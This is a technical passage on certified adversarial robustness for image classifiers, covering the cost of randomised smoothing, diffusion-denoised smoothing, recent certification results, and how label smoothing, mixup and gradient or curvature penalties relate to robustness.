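Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using one graphics card of the time. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would therefore take about 42 hours. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of test images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker may also be able to force abstentions by making the vote close, even inside the certified radius.

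### Removing the noise before the vote

A diffusion model can clean up each noisy copy before the base classifier sees it. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combines existing diffusion models and classifiers in this way. The method adds noise of size σ, finds the stage of the diffusion process with the same ratio of noise to image, removes the noise in one step and classifies the result. The mathematics of the guarantee doesn't change, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

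One denoising step worked better than the many steps that diffusion models normally use to generate pictures. Carlini and colleagues suggest that repeated steps may add false details and destroy information about the original image.

On ImageNet, this method reached a clean accuracy of 82.8% and a certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, where the best earlier methods had certified 57%. At a radius of 3, it certified 13.1%, less than several earlier methods that trained networks specifically for noisy images.

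The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller. After further training on denoised images, the classifier had a clean accuracy of 91.2% and a certified accuracy of 65.5% at 0.5. An earlier method, which trained against attacks on the vote and also used extra data, had a clean accuracy of 80.1% and a certified accuracy of 63.4%. Much of the improvement was in clean accuracy. It can't all be attributed to denoising, because Carlini and colleagues' classifier was also trained on a large collection of ImageNet pictures.

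For comparison, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 90.83% and a robust accuracy of 70.90% at the same budget. The 70.90% is an upper bound from an attack, while the 65.5% for randomised smoothing is a lower bound with a statistical guarantee. The true gap may therefore be smaller than 5.4 points, or randomised smoothing may be the more robust method.

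Diffusion models also add to the computation. The CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy copies a second on an A100, a much more powerful processor than the one Cohen and colleagues used. At that rate, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set takes about two weeks on one processor.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, judges that guarantees like that of Cohen and colleagues have performed best among smoothing methods. Recent work has kept the formula but improved what happens before the vote. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the ordinary images that classifiers learn from. On ImageNet, it reports a clean accuracy of 79% and the following certified accuracies:

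| ℓ2 radius | Carlini and colleagues | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 38.1% | 56% |

The figures for Carlini and colleagues use the best noise level for each radius, while the 2025 figures all come from one classifier. That classifier certifies no predictions at a radius of 2. Even at 1.5, the guarantee covers a change of only about 1/255 to every pixel.

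*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) instead chooses a different noise level σ for each image. Heavy noise can give a large certified radius for an image that is easy to recognise, but it may hide the features needed to recognise a harder one. Because an attacker might change the chosen σ as well as the label, the method uses randomised smoothing twice, once to choose σ and once to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher than with earlier methods that adapt the noise, by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 15.7% at 1.0. Prediction took about 60% more computation than ordinary randomised smoothing.

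*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, but it measures perturbations by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. These figures are not comparable with the ℓ2 results, because an ℓ1 budget of 3.0 spread evenly over all 3,072 values allows only about a quarter of a step in each. The paper also reports certification almost ten times as fast. The method replaces sampling with a calculation based on a locally linear approximation of the network. Networks can be far from linear near an image, so the guarantee's reliability depends on how well the method controls the approximation's error.

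### Softer labels and blended images

Label smoothing and mixup are mainly ways to improve accuracy on new images. With ten classes and a typical amount of label smoothing, the training label gives the correct class a probability of 0.91 and each other class 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's score exceeds each other score by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, whereas with an ordinary label a larger gap always lowers the loss.

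Robustness depends on the lead divided by how fast an attack can reduce it, so a smaller lead does not by itself make a network more or less robust. For example, halving every score halves both quantities and leaves the decision boundary unchanged. Label smoothing can therefore reduce overconfidence, and perhaps the standard generalisation gap, without narrowing the accuracy–robustness gap.

Label smoothing can also make a weak attack fail, so that the network looks more robust than it is. If the attacker uses the softened label in the loss, the gradient is almost zero wherever the network already fits that label. Attacking the difference between class scores avoids this problem, as it does with other vanishing gradients.

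In mixup, the two images and their labels share the same blending weight λ:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Mixup encourages the network's output to change gradually along the line between two images. But two photographs are usually much further apart than an attack can move either of them, and an attack can change an image in directions that hardly follow any such line. Mixup may therefore reduce ordinary overfitting without closing the gap between accuracy and robustness. In adversarial training, it reduced the drop in robust accuracy late in training but did not work better than early stopping.

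Mixup seems more useful when combined with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over predictions on noisy copies of an image. In results listed by Carlini and colleagues, SmoothMix, a version of mixup designed for this purpose, certified 57.9% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 43% for the original smoothing method. A certificate covers every attack within its radius, so a weak attack can't explain this gain. But other training methods for randomised smoothing did about as well, including one that penalises inconsistent predictions on noisy copies (58.1%).

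### Penalties on slope and curvature

A gradient penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in each training image. For example, adding ε Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ| to the training loss approximates adversarial training with one gradient-sign step.

A gradient penalty relies on a linear approximation of the loss around each training image, which fails if the gradient changes nearby. A network can lower the penalty by making the loss flat at each training image and steep a short distance away. A one-step attack may then move in a poor direction, while PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, may still succeed. Good results against a one-step attack therefore don't show that a gradient penalty has narrowed the gap between accuracy and robustness.

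A curvature penalty tries to prevent this by limiting how fast the gradient changes. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance everywhere within an ℓ2 distance r of the image, then:

increase in loss ≤ r‖∇ₓL‖ + Kr²/2

If the gradient and K were both small, the network would be robust even to strong attacks. But training can check the curvature only at some points and in some directions, so the penalty doesn't prove that the curvature stays within K throughout the perturbation budget. TRADES avoids the approximation by using a multi-step attack to compute its penalty. This narrows the accuracy–robustness gap but lowers clean accuracy.

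Simple penalties can easily be too strong. In a linear classifier, penalising the absolute size of the weights limits the damage from an ℓ∞ attack. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this penalty to the first layer of an MNIST network, but with a coefficient of 0.0025 the network could not get below 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients allowed it to learn but did not reduce overfitting. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked on the same kind of network.

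The weight penalty keeps shrinking the weights even when an image is safely classified, whereas the pressure from adversarial training fades once the correct class has a large enough lead under attack. The weight penalty also overestimates the damage a perturbation can do in networks with several classes, because one perturbation usually can't have the worst possible effect on every class score at once.
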